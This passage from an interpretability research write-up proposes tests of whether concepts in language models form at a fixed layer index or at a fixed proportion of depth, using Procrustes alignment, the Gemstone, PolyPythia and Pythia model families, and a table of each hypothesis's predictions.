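The fitted mapping includes the other two as special cases, so it will always do at least as well on the concepts used to fit it. A fair comparison therefore uses held-out concepts, with shuffled layers as the baseline.

The directions can't be copied across unchanged. Oskin compared two models trained from different seeds and aligned them by their outputs, but their concepts still lay in almost unrelated directions, about 90° apart. Researchers therefore need a rotation for each pair of layers. If X and Y contain the two models' centred vectors for the same ordinary text, the best rotation is

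R = UVᵀ, where XᵀY = UΣVᵀ

This is the orthogonal Procrustes solution, and the right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. A direction w in the first model becomes wR in the second. The fit should exclude the texts used to test the concepts. It should also use far more tokens than the stream has dimensions, because a rotation can fit a few points by chance. Oskin gives some reason to think this could work, since a rotation fitted only to ordinary text within one model mapped a whole set of concepts from layer to layer with an R² of 0.93.

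Concepts may be easier to classify at later layers. This would favour matching by proportion, which pairs layer 12 of one model with layer 24 of a deeper one rather than with its layer 12. *Geometric Evolution Maps* shows how such an effect can mislead. Probes from just after a concept's main zone did better than probes from its peak in 69% of 493 cases, but they did better than probes from control layers at a similar depth only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance.

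Running the transfer in both directions would help. From the 64-layer model to the 32-layer one, matching by proportion pairs layer 24 with layer 12, while matching by index pairs it with layer 24. Proportional matching therefore gives the earlier layer in this direction and the later layer in the other. If it works better in both directions, the advantage of later layers can't be the reason.

Directions may also transfer well between many pairs of layers because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. Repeating the test on only what each layer adds would give a clearer result. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compared only models with the same tokenizer and recommends comparing independently trained ones. Both conditions apply to this test too.

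### What existing models already allow

Some of these tests don't require new models. Most families of models become wider as they become deeper, so a simple comparison mixes the two effects. Suppose the onset follows

log o = a + b log L + c log W

where W is the width. If width grows in proportion to depth, the measured slope is b + c. A concept at a fixed proportion (b = 1) that moves earlier in wider models (c = −1) would then seem to have a fixed index. To separate b from c, researchers need models in which depth and width vary independently. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) trained such a set, with 30 combinations of width and depth and between 2 and 80 layers.

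Among public models, the Gemstones are the best starting point. There are 22 main models with 3 to 80 layers and 11 different widths. Each trained on 350 billion tokens from the same dataset, and the *gemstone models* collection includes checkpoints for every 2 billion tokens. The names give the width and then the number of layers. Three pairs are especially useful:

| Pair | What stays similar | Onset in the shallower model (invented) | Fixed index | Fixed proportion |
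|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256x23 and 256x80 | Width | 6 | 6 | 21 |
| 768x3 and 768x45 | Width | 2 | 2 | 30 |
| 3072x12 and 2048x27 | Parameter count | 4 | 4 | 9 |

*Gemstone-256x80* and *Gemstone-256x23* provide the best test at a fixed width, with predictions 15 layers apart. *Gemstone-768x3* is too shallow for most concepts, which makes it a useful test too. If a concept has its onset at layer 12 of the 45-layer model because it needs twelve layers, the three-layer model shouldn't have it at all.

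*Gemstone-2048x27* and *Gemstone-3072x12* both have about 2 billion parameters, but they are a weaker pair because McLeish and colleagues had trouble training their widest models. The researchers had to change the starting weights and learning rate of the 12-layer model, whose loss also spiked at 100 billion tokens.

Another drawback of the Gemstones is their initialization. McLeish and colleagues set the initial scale of each layer's output weights partly by its layer number, regardless of the model's total depth. Layer 12 therefore starts with output weights of the same scale in any two models of the same width, which might itself encourage concepts to form at a fixed index. A new ladder should use the same initial scale for every layer's output weights, or compare both methods.

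The Gemstones also have only one main run per shape, so they can't show how much the onset varies by chance. The PolyPythias can, because they include ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues combined all layers into one weighted representation for their probes, so estimating σ would require probing each layer separately. Ten runs would give σ to within about 24%. The three smallest sizes all have six layers but different widths, so the same probes would also show whether width alone moves an onset.

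Concepts for this comparison should not depend on the model's own answers. Runs had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but agreement between them was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A concept such as "the model answers correctly" would therefore have different examples in each run.

The original Pythia models have only one run per size. *Pythia* (2023) explains that 25 seeds would have cost about $10 million. The 1B and 1.4B models can still be compared, because they have the same width but different depths, 16 and 24 layers. A concept at layer 6 of the 1B model should appear at layer 6 of the 1.4B model if its layer is fixed, or at layer 9 if its relative depth is fixed. With σ = 2 and one run of each model, a three-layer difference is too small for a firm conclusion, but the comparison could show whether a larger study is worthwhile.

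### What each explanation predicts

The table assumes that a concept first appears at layer 12 of a standard 32-layer model. For the fourth test, which uses 64-layer models, "the same layer" means the layer found in the standard design.

| Test | Fixed index | Fixed proportion | Shared order only | Model-specific layout | Measurement artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth ladder | Layer 12 at 16, 32 and 64 layers; absent at 8 | Layers 3, 6, 12 and 24 | Same order of concepts, but no common formula for their layers | Order and layers change between seeds | Onsets move with the texts or threshold, or controls have the same onsets |
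| Known steps | Each step keeps its layer, and the shallow models predict the answer's onset | Spacing doubles when depth doubles | Same order, with irregular spacing | Spacing changes between seeds | Probes find the steps even in models that fail the task |
| Probes and patching | Probe onset stays; causal onset stays if the model uses the concept at once | Both onsets move with depth | Both methods give the same order | Neither onset follows a pattern across seeds | Probe onset stays, but patching doesn't confirm it |
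| Changed layers | The same layer or a later one, depending on the unit | The same layer in every design | Same order in every design | Layers vary as much between seeds as between designs | The result depends on where researchers read the activations |
| Transferred directions | Matched index wins in both directions | Matched proportion wins in both directions | The fitted mapping wins on held-out concepts | No mapping carries over to held-out concepts | Shuffled layers do as well |
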